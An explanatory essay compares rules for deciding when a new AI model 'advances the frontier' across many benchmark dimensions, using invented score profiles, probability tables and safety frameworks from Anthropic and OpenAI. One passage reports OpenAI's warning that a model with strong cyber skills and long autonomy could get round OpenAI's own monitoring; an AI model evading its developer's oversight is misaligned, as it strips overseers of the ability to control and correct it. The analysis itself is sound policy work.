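# What counts as advancing the AI capability frontier when capabilities have many dimensions

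## Why "advancing the frontier" needs a definition

The AI capability frontier is the best performance that AI systems have reached at a given time, and a new model "advances the frontier" when it exceeds that level. On a single test, the highest score so far marks the frontier, and a higher one advances it. The frontier is harder to define for AI systems as a whole because they do many kinds of work, from writing software to reading charts, and the system that is best at one kind is often not the best at another.

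In November 2026, Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, announced a 14-day wait after training before the company uses certain new models in research meant to improve later ones. The wait applies to "each model that advances the frontier", in the wording of CNA's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*. Suppose Anthropic trains a model that beats every rival at coding but falls short of one of them at mathematics. Whether researchers must wait two weeks or can start using the model the same day depends on the definition of "advances the frontier".

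*Concepts in Advanced AI Governance*, a survey of 101 definitions of advanced AI by the legal research institute LawAI, cites a finding by Murdick and others that an analyst's definition of "AI" research affects the measures used to compare countries and laboratories, and therefore which nation looks "ahead". The survey also describes a legal definition that stopped serving its purpose. In the 1990s, US export controls defined a "high-performance computer" by a fixed speed, initially 195 million theoretical operations per second. Ordinary progress in chips kept overtaking this threshold, so officials had to change it six times within a decade. A relative phrase like "advances the frontier" avoids this problem because the standard rises as the best models improve. But it only works if people know which models set the standard and how to compare a new model with them when it scores higher on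 some measures and lower on others.

### Benchmarks, profiles and comparison sets

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring method, so that testers can give different systems the same problems. For example, USAMO 2026 consists of that year's US mathematical olympiad problems, and OSWorld consists of tasks that a system must carry out by operating a computer. A capability dimension is one kind of task on which testers score systems separately, such as coding or mathematics. Testers may use one or several benchmarks to measure how well systems do on a dimension.

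A system's score profile is the list of its scores, one for each dimension. The example profiles here use scores from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the technical report on its model Claude Mythos Preview, as tabulated in R&D World's *Claude Mythos leads 17 of 18 benchmarks Anthropic measured*. They measure coding with SWE-bench Pro, maths with USAMO, computer use with OSWorld, and vision with CharXiv (questions about scientific charts, here answered without tools). In that order, Mythos Preview's profile is 77.8, 97.6, 79.6, 86.1. The profile of Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's previous frontier model, is 53.4, 42.3, 72.7, 61.5. The profile of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 is 57.7, 95.2, 75.0 and a blank, because the table has no CharXiv score for it.

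Blanks like that one matter because they shrink the comparison set, which is the group of rival systems a new system is judged against, such as all publicly released models or all models from other companies. According to R&D World, Mythos Preview led on 17 of 18 benchmarks. The exception was MMMLU, a test of knowledge in many languages, where its 92.7 fell inside the range of 92.6 to 93.6 given for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. On seven rows of the table, though, the only other score belongs to Opus 4.6, so Anthropic's new model leads only Anthropic's old one there. Mythos Preview is ahead of at least one model from another company on ten rows, which is still a very strong result but a different claim from leading on 17 of 18.

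### Partial and total orders

If one athlete wins the 100 metres and another wins the long jump, we cannot tell from these results which is the better athlete. But if a third athlete runs slower and jumps less far than the sprinter, the sprinter is better than the third, at least in these two events. So we can rank some pairs of athletes from these results, but not others.

Mathematicians call a ranking of this kind a partial order. Score profile *x* is at least as good as profile *y* if *xᵢ* ≥ *yᵢ* for every dimension *i*. If *x* is at least as good as *y*, and *y* is at least as good as *z*, then *x* is at least as good as *z*. Two profiles that are each at least as good as the other must be identical. A total order also requires any two items to be comparable, which a partial order does not guarantee. Heights and finishing times in a single race form total orders.

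Adding a scoring rule turns the first kind into the second. Decathlon officials use a published table to convert each result into points, then add up the points so that any two athletes can be ranked. A different table might produce a different winner.

AI models can also lead on one test and trail on another. In the figures that R&D World reproduces, GPT-5.4 scored 95.2 on the olympiad problems and Opus 4.6 scored 42.3. On GraphWalks, which tests whether a model can trace connections through a very long text, Opus 4.6 scored 38.7 and GPT-5.4 scored 21.4. Neither model does at least as well as the other on every test, so the partial order doesn't rank them. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models, can rank them because it combines its results into a single Intelligence Index, on which GPT-5.4 scored 57 and Opus 4.6 scored 53. The Epoch Capabilities Index, of which Anthropic keeps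 an internal version, also gives each model one number.

*Accounting for the Neglected Dimensions of AI Progress* (Martínez-Plumed, Avin and colleagues, 2018) borrows from economics to explain when many numbers can legitimately be reduced to one. It describes an AI system by its performance, which may have several components, and by eight kinds of resource that the system consumes, including data, computation and human labour. A user can combine all of these into a single measure of usefulness if the user's preferences are complete and transitive. Preferences are complete if, for any two systems, the user either prefers one or is indifferent between them. They are transitive if a user who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.

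The condition applies to one user at a time. A software firm and a hospital that reads scans may each have orderly preferences and still rank the same two models in opposite orders. For cases where the right function is unknown or varies between users, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues proposed checking whether a system expands the Pareto surface, which is the set of systems that no other system matches or beats on every dimension. Their dimensions include costs. The examples below deal only with capabilities, but adding price or speed as further dimensions would not change the logic.

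### Three invented models

A small example makes it possible to compare the rules exactly. P and Q are two existing models from rival companies, and N is a new one. Testers have scored each of them out of 100 on coding, maths, computer use and vision, in that order:

- P: 80, 60, 50, 70
- Q: 70, 75, 45, 80
- N: 82, 65, 60, 68

Like the two athletes, P and Q have different strengths, with P better at coding and computer use and Q better at maths and vision. N scores higher than P on three dimensions but two points lower on vision. It scores much higher than Q on coding and computer use, but 10 points lower on maths and 12 points lower on vision. Whether N advances the frontier depends on which of four rules one applies.

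| Rule | N advances the frontier if | N's result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any-dimension rule | it beats every rival on at least one dimension | first on coding and on computer use | Yes |
| Dominance rule | against every rival, it is at least as good on all dimensions and better on at least one | behind P on vision; behind Q on maths and vision | No |
| Non-dominated rule | no rival is at least as good on every dimension | both rivals are behind it on coding | Yes |
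| Weighted-index rule, equal weights | its combined score exceeds that of every rival | mean of 68.75, against 67.5 for Q and 65 for P | Yes |

The last row uses the plain average, which is only one of many possible weightings.

### Two senses of "advance"

The word "advance" can mean a position or a movement. A company may say that it has advanced beyond its rivals, meaning that it is ahead of them, or that it has advanced the state of the art, meaning that the best available performance has improved.

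In the example, the best scores were 80, 75, 50 and 80 before N and 82, 75, 60 and 80 with it, so N moved the frontier outward on two of the four dimensions. A model that does this is usually also ahead of its rivals on those dimensions, which is probably why people switch between the two meanings. But a model can do either without the other. Suppose that before N appeared, the maker of P had released a cheaper version that scored 78 on coding. It would have been eight points ahead of Q, the only rival, but the best coding score would have stayed at 80. Or suppose that a week after N, the maker of Q releases a model that scores 90 on coding. N is no longer ahead, but it still raised the best score from 80 to 82 when it came out.

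Much of the difference depends on which models are in the comparison set. If the set contains every existing model, including the company's own earlier ones, then beating all of them on a dimension means raising the best score on it. If the set excludes the company's own models, the company can repeatedly "advance", in the sense of leading its rivals, without raising the best score.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) discusses both a company's position relative to its competitors and its effect on how fast the whole field moves. Amodei hopes for a "Race to the Top", in which a careful company draws competitors towards its own safety practices, and he thinks this works better if that company is in the lead. He adds that "being ahead also accelerates the field". Someone could accept the first claim and doubt the second, or worry that a company nowhere near the lead is accelerating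 the field.

Anthropic's descriptions of its models vary in a similar way. The *System Card* calls Mythos Preview the company's "most capable frontier model to date", which compares it only with earlier Anthropic models. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Announcements* described two later models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, as having "set a new bar in coding, finance, and the sciences". This is a claim of progress in three named areas, and it doesn't cover other capabilities.

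### Released and internal models

"Best available performance" also depends on who has access. Companies finish training a model some time before they sell it, if they sell it at all. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes an essay in which Amodei describes two kinds of delay. Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers, the software that detects harmful requests. It had also "delayed full internal deployment of a frontier model", so for a time even its own staff had only limited use of it.

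Some models are never released, or at least have no release date. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) covers a company report on a model known only as "Model 2", which Anthropic's staff used heavily for coding and generating data. The company saw a "noticeable improvement" on many internal tasks and had no plans to release the model. Other models are released after a delay. The blog Tech Trenches cites a post in which Amodei said that Anthropic had held Mythos back from February to June, and had likely given up a good part of a several-month lead by doing so.

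The gap between the two kinds of frontier can be large. In April 2026, Mythos Preview scored 77.8 on SWE-bench Pro, but only Anthropic and selected partners could use it. GPT-5.4 had the best score among the generally available models in the same table, at 57.7. If a customer and an Anthropic engineer had each cited the top score of the models they could use as "the frontier in coding" that month, their correct answers would have differed by about 20 points.

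Outsiders can check a comparison set of released models, but mostly not one that includes internal models. Companies are not much better placed, since each can normally test its own unreleased models but not its competitors'. Yet excluding internal models altogether is awkward for a rule like Anthropic's, whose 14 days start when training ends, normally before any customer has the new model.

The choice can turn every "Yes" in the table into a "No". Suppose the maker of P has an unreleased model that scores 85, 70, 65 and 75, for an average of 73.75. It beats N on all four dimensions. If the comparison set includes that model, N fails all four rules, because it leads on no dimension, a rival dominates it, and its average is no longer the best. People outside the company would not know about the model, so to them N would still pass three of the four rules.

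## Leading on any one dimension

Under the any-dimension rule, a lead on one capability dimension is enough. Let *x* be the new model's score profile and *C* the comparison set. The model advances the frontier if, for some dimension *i*,

*xᵢ* > *yᵢ* for every rival *y* in *C*.

The model has to beat all its rivals on the same dimension, and a tie for first place is not enough. Suppose a new model scores 75 on coding, 70 on maths, 40 on computer use and 60 on vision. It beats Q at coding and P at maths, but P is still the best at coding and Q is still the best at maths. The new model doesn't lead on computer use or vision either, so it fails the rule.

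A margin makes the rule stricter. If *δᵢ* is the minimum lead that counts on dimension *i*, the condition becomes *xᵢ* ≥ *yᵢ* + *δᵢ* for every rival. In the running example, N leads by 2 points at coding (82 against P's 80) and by 10 at computer use (60 against P's 50). With a margin of 5 on every dimension, N still advances the frontier, but only because of its lead at computer use. With a margin of 11, N doesn't advance the frontier.

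### The case for the rule

Someone who wants a lead on one dimension to count as an advance of the whole frontier could argue as follows:

1. Some dangers come from a single capability.
2. Rivals respond to a lead in a single market, so even a narrow lead can speed up the field.
3. A promise of restraint should bind where the harm arises.
4. So a lead on one dimension should be enough to trigger the promise.

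Cyber offence is the clearest example of a danger from a single capability, because a model that excels at it would be just as useful to a hacker if it were poor at unrelated tasks such as reading charts. The Decoder's *Anthropic leak reveals new model Claude Mythos with dramatically higher scores* quotes a leaked company draft that called Mythos "far ahead of any other AI model in cyber capabilities". In June 2026, Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that models like Mythos could disrupt the financial sector and critical infrastructure. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to its launch partners and to over 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, so they could look for flaws in their own systems.

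This example doesn't quite support the rule, though. The danger depends on how good a model is at hacking, not on how far ahead of other models it is. If four companies released equally capable hacking models on the same day, none of them would lead, and the world would probably be in more danger than if only one had. Hacking also draws on several abilities. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on severe risks, warns that a model with strong cyber skills could get round OpenAI's own monitoring if it can also work for a long time without human direction.

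The evidence that rivals respond to narrow leads is thinner. Amodei asserts that being ahead accelerates the field, and the blogger thezvi agrees in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, but neither offers data. Amodei does describe competitors reacting to one difference between companies. When new recruits chose Anthropic because of a safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he reports that those companies then nearly always take more interest in the practice. But this is a chief executive's account of his own company's influence, and it concerns safety practices rather than capabilities.

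OpenAI's framework allows the company to lower its safeguards in a category if another developer releases a system with dangerous capability in that category and without comparable safeguards. The change must not meaningfully raise the overall risk, and OpenAI must acknowledge it publicly and stay more protective than the other developer. So at least one company has planned for a response to a rival's progress in a single area. The plan doesn't show that OpenAI has ever responded this way, and it could apply even if the rival weren't in the lead.

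Anthropic's 14-day wait is a useful test of where the harm arises. The wait is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems. There is some evidence that this has begun. According to a Reuters report in the Straits Times, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI.

Skill at AI research matters most here. If it is on the list of dimensions, the any-dimension rule covers every model that leads on it, even one that is mediocre at everything else. But the rule also covers a model that leads only at vision, where a wait would do little to serve the rule's purpose. And it doesn't cover a model that is second best at AI research and leads on no other dimension. Such a model could still greatly speed up its maker's work, especially if the leading model belongs to a competitor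 and the maker can't use it.

So the argument gives a reason to act on a lead in AI research or hacking, but its conclusion covers a lead in any capability. To defend the broader rule, one could add that nobody knows in advance which capability will turn out to be dangerous, and that a false alarm does little harm. How much harm it does depends on how long the rule makes a company wait. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers 14 days hopelessly short, and compares the wait to driving through fog near the Grand Canyon at 85 km/h instead of 90. If he is right that the wait is a minor burden, applying it to a few models too many does little harm. Reuters reports that Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days, and at that length each false alarm would burden a company much more.

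### One domain, but an absolute level

AI companies already publish safety frameworks under which a single capability can make a model too dangerous to use without extra protection. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic co-founded, describes how developers commonly list certain capabilities beforehand, then test whether a new model has any of them.

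OpenAI's framework, in its version of April 2025, has three Tracked Categories: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has a High and a Critical threshold. A model that reaches High in one category needs safeguards against the associated risk before release, however weak it is in the other two. A model that reaches Critical needs them during development as well. In symbols, the trigger is

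*xᵢ* ≥ *Tᵢ* for some dimension *i*,

where *Tᵢ* is a fixed threshold. This has the same "at least one" form as the any-dimension rule, but the number to beat is different. OpenAI doesn't measure its models against the best rival. In biology, a model is High if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats, compared with the tools available in 2021. In self-improvement, it is High if its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with how those researchers worked in 2024.

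Either kind of trigger can therefore be met without the other. Suppose a company set its coding threshold at 85. N leads at coding with 82 but doesn't reach the threshold. A later model with 86 would reach it even if a rival already had 90. A company that is always in second place would never trigger a rule about leads, but its models would eventually cross every fixed threshold.

OpenAI's model Astra shows that capability in one domain can be enough to require stronger safeguards. In *Path to Astra*, published in September 2026, OpenAI concluded that Astra was its first model to meet the Critical threshold in cybersecurity and that it needed such safeguards. OpenAI had already begun to change its practices in August. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that the company was rewriting its framework after Astra came near the threshold,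 and puts the overhead of its new monitoring at about 20% of compute. In November, OpenAI rated a second model, GPT-6 Cyber, Critical in the same domain. GPT-6 Cyber counts under a fixed threshold even if it doesn't beat Astra and everyone else's models, which a rule about leads would require.

A framework can also attach different consequences to different domains. The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* points out that cybersecurity is the only one of the framework's three categories in which a High rating triggers safeguards against misalignment, where a model pursues harmful aims of its own. But under a rule with a single consequence, such as a 14-day wait, a lead in vision brings the same delay as a lead in AI research.

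Developers do compare models with one another under these frameworks, but mostly at an earlier stage. OpenAI's list of systems to test includes any agentic system (one that can carry out tasks by itself) that represents "a substantial increase in the capability frontier". When it is unclear whether the framework covers a system, the company's Safety Advisory Group decides. The Frontier Model Forum describes the reverse case, in which a developer can infer that a new model is safe because it scores consistently lower on biology tests than an older model the developer judged safe. Both comparisons help developers decide how much testing a model needs. A higher score than every earlier model is a reason to look more closely, but doesn't show that the model is dangerous.

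### Almost everyone leads somewhere

The main objection to the any-dimension rule is that it becomes very easy to satisfy as the list of dimensions grows. Suppose *m* developers are equally good, so that each has the same chance of coming first on any given dimension, and suppose that the results on different dimensions are independent and there are no ties. The chance that a given developer comes first on one dimension is 1/*m*, so the chance that it doesn't is 1 − 1/*m*. The chance that it comes first on none of *k* dimensions is (1 − 1/*m*)^*k*. The chance that it leads somewhere is therefore

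1 − (1 − 1/*m*)^*k*.

| Number of dimensions | Chance that a given developer leads somewhere, out of 4 | Chance that all 4 lead somewhere | Chance that a given developer leads somewhere, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 0% | 10% |
| 5 | 76% | 23% | 41% |
| 10 | 94% | 78% | 65% |
| 19 | 99.6% | 98% | 86% |

Nineteen dimensions is a realistic number, since the comparison of Mythos Preview with its rivals used 18 benchmarks. With about that many, four equally good developers could nearly always all truthfully claim to lead on at least one.

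The table probably overstates the chance that each company leads on some dimension, because real developers differ in quality and a model that is good at one kind of task tends to be good at others. But a company can raise that chance by splitting one category into several, and comparisons usually raise it too, because they set the company's newest model against rival models that are some months old.

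How bad this is depends on what people use the rule for. If a company advertises that its model "advances the frontier", and almost any competent company could say the same, customers learn very little from the claim. If a company promises to wait 14 days after training such a model, the promise covers nearly every major model it makes. That might be more than the company intended, but people who worry about recursive self-improvement may well prefer it. In both cases, "advances the frontier" means little more than "is a major model".

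### Margins and noise

One remedy is to ignore small leads, many of which are due to chance. A benchmark is a sample of tasks, and a different sample of the same kind would have given slightly different scores. The typical size of this variation is the standard error, which is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*) for a model that solves a share *p* of *n* tasks. For a model that solves 80% of 500 tasks, it is about 1.8 percentage points.

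The difference between two models' scores is noisier than either score, because both scores vary. If N and P scored 82 and 80 on a coding test of 500 tasks, the standard error of the gap would be about 2.5 points, which is larger than the gap. By the usual convention, a difference counts only if it is at least about twice its standard error, or 5 points here. N's lead at coding would not count, but its 10-point lead at computer use would, on a test of the same length. Testers can measure the gap more precisely by using more tasks, or by comparing the models task by task, since both models tend to fail the same tasks.

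Some well-known benchmarks are much smaller than this. The US mathematical olympiad has six problems worth seven marks each, for a total of 42. Mythos Preview scored 97.6% and GPT-5.4 scored 95.2%, equivalent to 41 and 40 marks, so Mythos Preview leads at olympiad mathematics by the equivalent of one mark.

Besides chance in the choice of tasks, the wording or format of a question can affect a model's answers, which can also vary from one attempt to the next. The Frontier Model Forum therefore recommends asking the same question in several ways. Developers also need to distinguish between a model that can't do a task and one that refuses to do it. A model that declines to help with hacking will look weak at hacking, so OpenAI tests a version that rarely refuses.

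A margin that works for one benchmark may be too small when models are compared on many. Suppose a model is exactly as good as its only rival, and noise alone puts it ahead by more than the margin 2.5% of the time on any single dimension. Over 19 independent dimensions, the chance of at least one false lead is 1 − 0.975^19, or about 38%. To bring that chance down to 2.5%, the margin on each dimension would have to rise from about two standard errors to about three.

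A margin also does little to stop a developer from qualifying through a real lead on one of many dimensions. If it reduced each of four developers' chance of a clear lead on a given dimension from 25% to 10%, each would still have an 86% chance of at least one clear lead across 19 dimensions.

Requiring a margin also has drawbacks. On a test where the best score is 97.6 out of 100, no new model can lead by 5 points, so the rule stops covering that dimension just when models have become very good at it. Progress in small steps may also never count. If five companies in turn release a model that scores 2 points more than the last, the best score rises by 10 points, but none of the five has a 5-point lead. Measuring each model against the last one that counted can fix this, since the third model would then pass with a gain of 6 points.

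For a promise of restraint, noise may even be a reason to move the margin in the other direction. Suppose N had scored 79 at coding against P's 80. N might easily be the better coder, so a careful company would wait 14 days anyway. Its condition would be *xᵢ* > *yᵢ* − *δᵢ*, which counts a model unless it is clearly behind. OpenAI reasoned like this about a fixed threshold. *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that the company paused some work with Astra when it could not rule out that the model had reached the Critical level. OpenAI also regards any single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do, since people may later find better ways to use it. But a cautious margin counts even more models, which makes the original problem worse, and a company can't choose one margin that suits both its advertising and its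 promises.

### Shorter lists

Another remedy is to fix a short list of dimensions in advance. With four equally good developers and three dimensions, a given developer has a 58% chance of leading on at least one, compared with 99.6% for 19 dimensions. A fixed list also prevents a company from searching dozens of results afterward for one where it came first.

A short list of dimensions can leave out an important one. In July 2026, the thresholds in the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic's voluntary safety framework, covered chemical and biological weapons, misaligned systems in high-stakes settings, and automated research. They didn't cover cyber offence, although Mythos Preview had caused the most alarm in that area. Anthropic assesses cyber offence under a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, which it wrote to comply with the Californian law SB 53 and other regulations.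 Someone who took their list of dimensions only from the Responsible Scaling Policy would have missed the lead in hacking that Anthropic had claimed in its drafts.

A narrower option is to count only dangerous capabilities. In his June essay, Amodei proposed compulsory testing for four risks: cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control of AI systems, and automated research that could accelerate the other three. He would let the government block a model only for these risks. Under a list like this, a lead in reading charts or writing advertisements doesn't count.

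OpenAI has published criteria for such a list. It tracks a capability that could plausibly lead to severe harm (thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage) if testers can measure the capability, people couldn't already cause the harm without frontier AI, and the harm would be immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI removed persuasion in 2025 because it didn't meet the criteria. It also moved nuclear and radiological capabilities to a secondary list, partly because nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development without classified information. So a capability can drop off the main list because it is hard to measure, even if the danger is large.

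Restricting the list to dangers also drops the competition part of the argument. A company that pulls ahead at office work might set off an expensive race even if its lead involves none of Amodei's four risks. It is also harder to tell who leads on dangerous capabilities than on ordinary ones, because companies have good reasons to keep some of the results private. OpenAI, for example, allows itself to redact or summarise material for safety reasons before publishing it.

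A deeper problem is that once every dimension on the list is a danger, a lead no longer obviously matters, since a fixed threshold tracks the danger more directly. The best reason I can give for keeping the comparison is that the first model to reach a dangerous level probably adds more risk than the fifth. OpenAI takes this into account by considering the risk that other companies' models already pose when it judges whether its safeguards are sufficient. This justifies considering rivals as well as the threshold, but not replacing the threshold with a lead.

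### A system that is good at one thing

A program that plays go far better than any human but can do nothing else helps show how these remedies differ. Suppose testers add go as a fifth dimension, on which P, Q and N score 20, 15 and 25. The program scores 100 on go and 0 on the other four dimensions. It leads by 75 points on go, so it passes the any-dimension rule whatever reasonable margin the rule requires, but its average over the five dimensions is only 20.

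In one sense this is the right answer, because the program has improved the best available performance at go. But few people would say that it had advanced the frontier of AI as a whole. Letting it trigger Anthropic's wait is odd but harmless, because Anthropic loses nothing if it can't use a go program for AI research.

Limiting the rule and its comparison set to general-purpose systems could exclude the program. Chess programs have been better than the best humans for decades, and if they are in the comparison set, no general-purpose model will lead at chess while they stay ahead. But the same restriction could also exempt a dangerous specialised system. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* describes a model built to find and exploit security flaws. OpenAI says the model helped develop working exploits for 948 vulnerabilities, 588 of them previously unknown,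 in the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. OpenAI released the model only to a small group of vetted customers.

If GPT-6 Cyber were useless at everything except hacking, it would have the same kind of score profile as the go program, very high on one dimension and zero on the rest. A list of dangerous capabilities would distinguish the two systems, because it includes hacking but not go. Neither the size of their leads nor a test of how general they are could do so.

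## Pareto rules: beating rivals on everything, or being beaten by none

The go program passes the any-dimension rule because that rule ignores everything the program can't do. Two other rules take every capability dimension into account. Both are named after the economist Vilfredo Pareto, which can be confusing because one is very hard to satisfy and the other is very easy.

A Pareto improvement is a change that makes at least one thing better and nothing worse. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues use this idea along with that of the Pareto surface, the set of options that no available alternative improves on in this way. They say automated phone lines were not a Pareto improvement on human call centres, because companies saved on wages but customers lost time and patience. Yet the phone lines probably did reach the Pareto surface, because no earlier way of answering calls was as cheap.

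### Two definitions

One score profile dominates another if it is at least as good on every dimension and better on at least one. Let *x* be the new model's profile and *C* the comparison set. Under the dominance rule, the model advances the frontier if, for every rival *y* in *C*,

*xᵢ* ≥ *yᵢ* for every dimension *i*, and *xᵢ* > *yᵢ* for at least one.

Under the non-dominated rule, the model advances the frontier if no rival *y* in *C* has

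*yᵢ* ≥ *xᵢ* for every dimension *i*.

In the running example, P scores 80 on coding, 60 on maths, 50 on computer use and 70 on vision. In the same order, Q scores 70, 75, 45 and 80, and the new model N scores 82, 65, 60 and 68. N would need at least 80, 75, 50 and 80 to dominate both rivals, so it falls short on maths and vision. It passes the non-dominated rule, which only requires it to beat each rival on at least one dimension, because its coding score is higher than both of theirs.

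Dominance is appealing because it applies to every user who prefers higher scores. If N dominated P and Q, no such user would have a reason to choose P or Q, whatever their mix of tasks. If N falls behind a rival on even one dimension, someone who cares only about that dimension will prefer the rival. Small deficits may be noise, though. N trails P by only 2 points on vision, so a tester who ignores deficits of less than 5 points would say that N dominates P, but still not Q.

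A model can pass the dominance rule without leading on any dimension. A model that scored 80, 75, 50 and 80 would only tie for first place on each dimension, but it would dominate both P and Q because it would combine their best scores.

The model that scored 75, 70, 40 and 60 failed the any-dimension rule but passes the non-dominated rule. It beats P at maths and Q at coding, so neither dominates it, and it adds a point to the Pareto surface.

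Whether such an all-rounder is an advance depends partly on whether people can combine models. A user who sends coding and computer tasks to P, and maths and vision tasks to Q, in effect has a system scoring 80, 75, 50 and 80, which dominates the all-rounder. If the comparison set includes such combinations, the non-dominated rule becomes the any-dimension rule, because a model can then avoid being dominated only by beating the best score on some dimension. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues consider such combinations for Atari games, where one system could play half of the games and another the rest. They point out that some costs add up, since somebody has to build both systems.

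### Adding cost as a dimension

Martínez-Plumed and colleagues count eight resources as dimensions: data, expert knowledge, software, hardware, human intervention, computation, network use and calendar time. A revised version of their paper, *Between Progress and Potential Impact of AI*, adds model size and energy use. Less is better for all of these, so one reverses their signs before comparing profiles.

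Suppose a new model scores 60, 50, 40 and 50, and P, Q and N all beat it on every capability. If cost also counts as a dimension, and the new model costs $1 per task while each of the others costs at least $5, then none of them is as good on every dimension, so the new model is on the Pareto surface.

Analysts use the term this way. For example, in November 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) placed Inkling 2 Mini, a Thinking Machines model, on the Pareto frontier for intelligence against active parameters, the adjustable numbers a model uses to process each piece of text. The model scored 20 on an index where the leading model scored 65.

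There are good reasons to count this as progress. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues observe that a large corporation may gladly pay for much more computing power to get a modest improvement, but that option is of little use to a start-up or a single researcher. They also think the surface could reveal risks to society, because malicious actors can get access to a powerful capability if it needs few resources. Someone worried about that would want to know when a cheap model reaches a level that only expensive ones had reached before, even though it breaks no records.

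When cost is one of the dimensions, some absurd advances qualify under the Pareto rule. A program that guesses at random can sit on the Pareto surface because it costs almost nothing to run. To exclude such cases, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues count an improvement only if it helps a known group of users, and they disregard extreme regions that nobody values. That is sensible, but somebody then has to decide which users matter, so the Pareto rule alone no longer determines what counts as an advance.

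Their study of DeepMind's go programs shows another difficulty: the surface depends on which dimensions are compared. They used playing strength, computing power and human input, which they measured by the strength of the players each program had learned from. AlphaGo Lee and AlphaGo Zero formed the surface. AlphaGo Fan wasn't on it because AlphaGo Zero played better, used less computing power and needed no human games. AlphaZero, which many people considered a breakthrough, wasn't on it either. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues attribute its importance to its generality, since it could also play chess and shogi. If they had added those games as dimensions, AlphaZero would have been on the surface, because the other programs couldn't play them.

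Including cost makes the dominance rule even harder to pass. According to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*, Anthropic's model ranked first of 74 on the Artificial Analysis index but was the most expensive of 73 per task. When price is a dimension, Fable 5.2 at this setting neither dominates any of the other models nor is dominated by them. Dominance still occurs between neighbouring models. Google's Gemini 4 Neon scored slightly higher than its Gemini 4 Carbon and cost about 17% less per task, so Neon dominates Carbon on those two dimensions.

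A single price is also a simplification, because users can tell many models to think for longer or shorter, so each of these models has a curve of scores at different costs. *Artificial Agency Program* (2026) proposes that a state-of-the-art system should do at least as well as every earlier model at every level of energy use, which is the dominance rule applied to curves. Comparing only top scores can miss differences between these curves. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, thezvi reads OpenAI's graphs as showing that recent OpenAI and Anthropic models have mostly similar top scores, but that OpenAI's models reach any given score far more cheaply. He adds that OpenAI selected the graphs to look this way.

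### Why one rule rarely applies and the other usually does

Suppose again that *m* equally good developers have independent results on *k* dimensions. A given developer has a 1/*m* chance of coming first on each dimension, so its chance of coming first on all of them is *m*^−*k*. With four developers and five dimensions, that is 1 in 1,024, or about 0.1%. Its chance of coming first on at least one dimension is 76%.

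The number of non-dominated systems, by contrast, tends to grow as dimensions are added. *On the average number of maxima in a set of vectors* (Bentley, Kung and colleagues, 1978) analyses how many to expect. Suppose 20 systems are scored on two independent dimensions and ranked from best to worst on the first. The system in place *i* is non-dominated if it beats all *i* − 1 systems above it on the second, and the chance of this is 1/*i*. Adding these chances gives 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/20, or about 3.6 non-dominated systems on average.

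The same reasoning works for more dimensions. The system in place *i* now has to be non-dominated among the top *i* on the remaining *k* − 1 dimensions. If *A*(*n*, *k*) is the expected number of non-dominated systems among *n* systems on *k* dimensions, then

*A*(*n*, *k*) = *A*(1, *k* − 1)/1 + *A*(2, *k* − 1)/2 + … + *A*(*n*, *k* − 1)/*n*,

and *A*(*n*, 1) = 1, because exactly one system is best on a single dimension.

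| Number of dimensions | Chance that a given developer out of 4 leads on all of them | Expected number of non-dominated systems out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 1 |
| 2 | 6.3% | 3.6 |
| 3 | 1.6% | 7.3 |
| 4 | 0.4% | 11.0 |
| 5 | 0.1% | 14.2 |

So with five independent dimensions, about 70% of systems would be on the Pareto surface. Adding dimensions can only make the rule less selective. A rival that beats a model on every dimension of a long list also beats it on every dimension of a shorter list taken from it, but one added dimension can be enough that the rival no longer beats the model on everything.

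Real scores aren't independent, so there should be fewer non-dominated models than the formula predicts. In *Sampling Preferences Yields Simple Trustworthiness Scores*, Steinle (2025) applied the Pareto test to two sets of trustworthiness results for language models. TrustLLM covers 21 models and six characteristics, such as privacy, fairness and truthfulness, and DecodingTrust covers 8 models and eight characteristics. Steinle found that 11 of the 21 TrustLLM models and 7 of the 8 DecodingTrust models were Pareto-optimal, his term for non-dominated. The formula predicts about 17 and 7.8. When he applied the test to the more detailed measurements behind each TrustLLM characteristic, it eliminated none of the 21 models.

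The DecodingTrust scores show that a small lead on one characteristic can keep a model on the surface. RedPajama has the worst toxicity score of all eight models, 18 against 80 for Llama-2 (higher is better). Llama-2 also beats it on five other characteristics and ties with it on fairness. But RedPajama scores 3 points higher on robustness to misleading examples, so Llama-2 doesn't dominate it. If a rival within 5 points of a model counted as matching it, RedPajama and another model, MPT, would drop off the surface, leaving five of the eight.

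Steinle then sampled as many as 100 million random sets of weights and recorded which model had the highest weighted score each time. Only 5 of the 11 TrustLLM models and 4 of the 7 DecodingTrust models ever came first. He concludes that Pareto optimality is a poor test because it admits many models that hardly anyone would choose.

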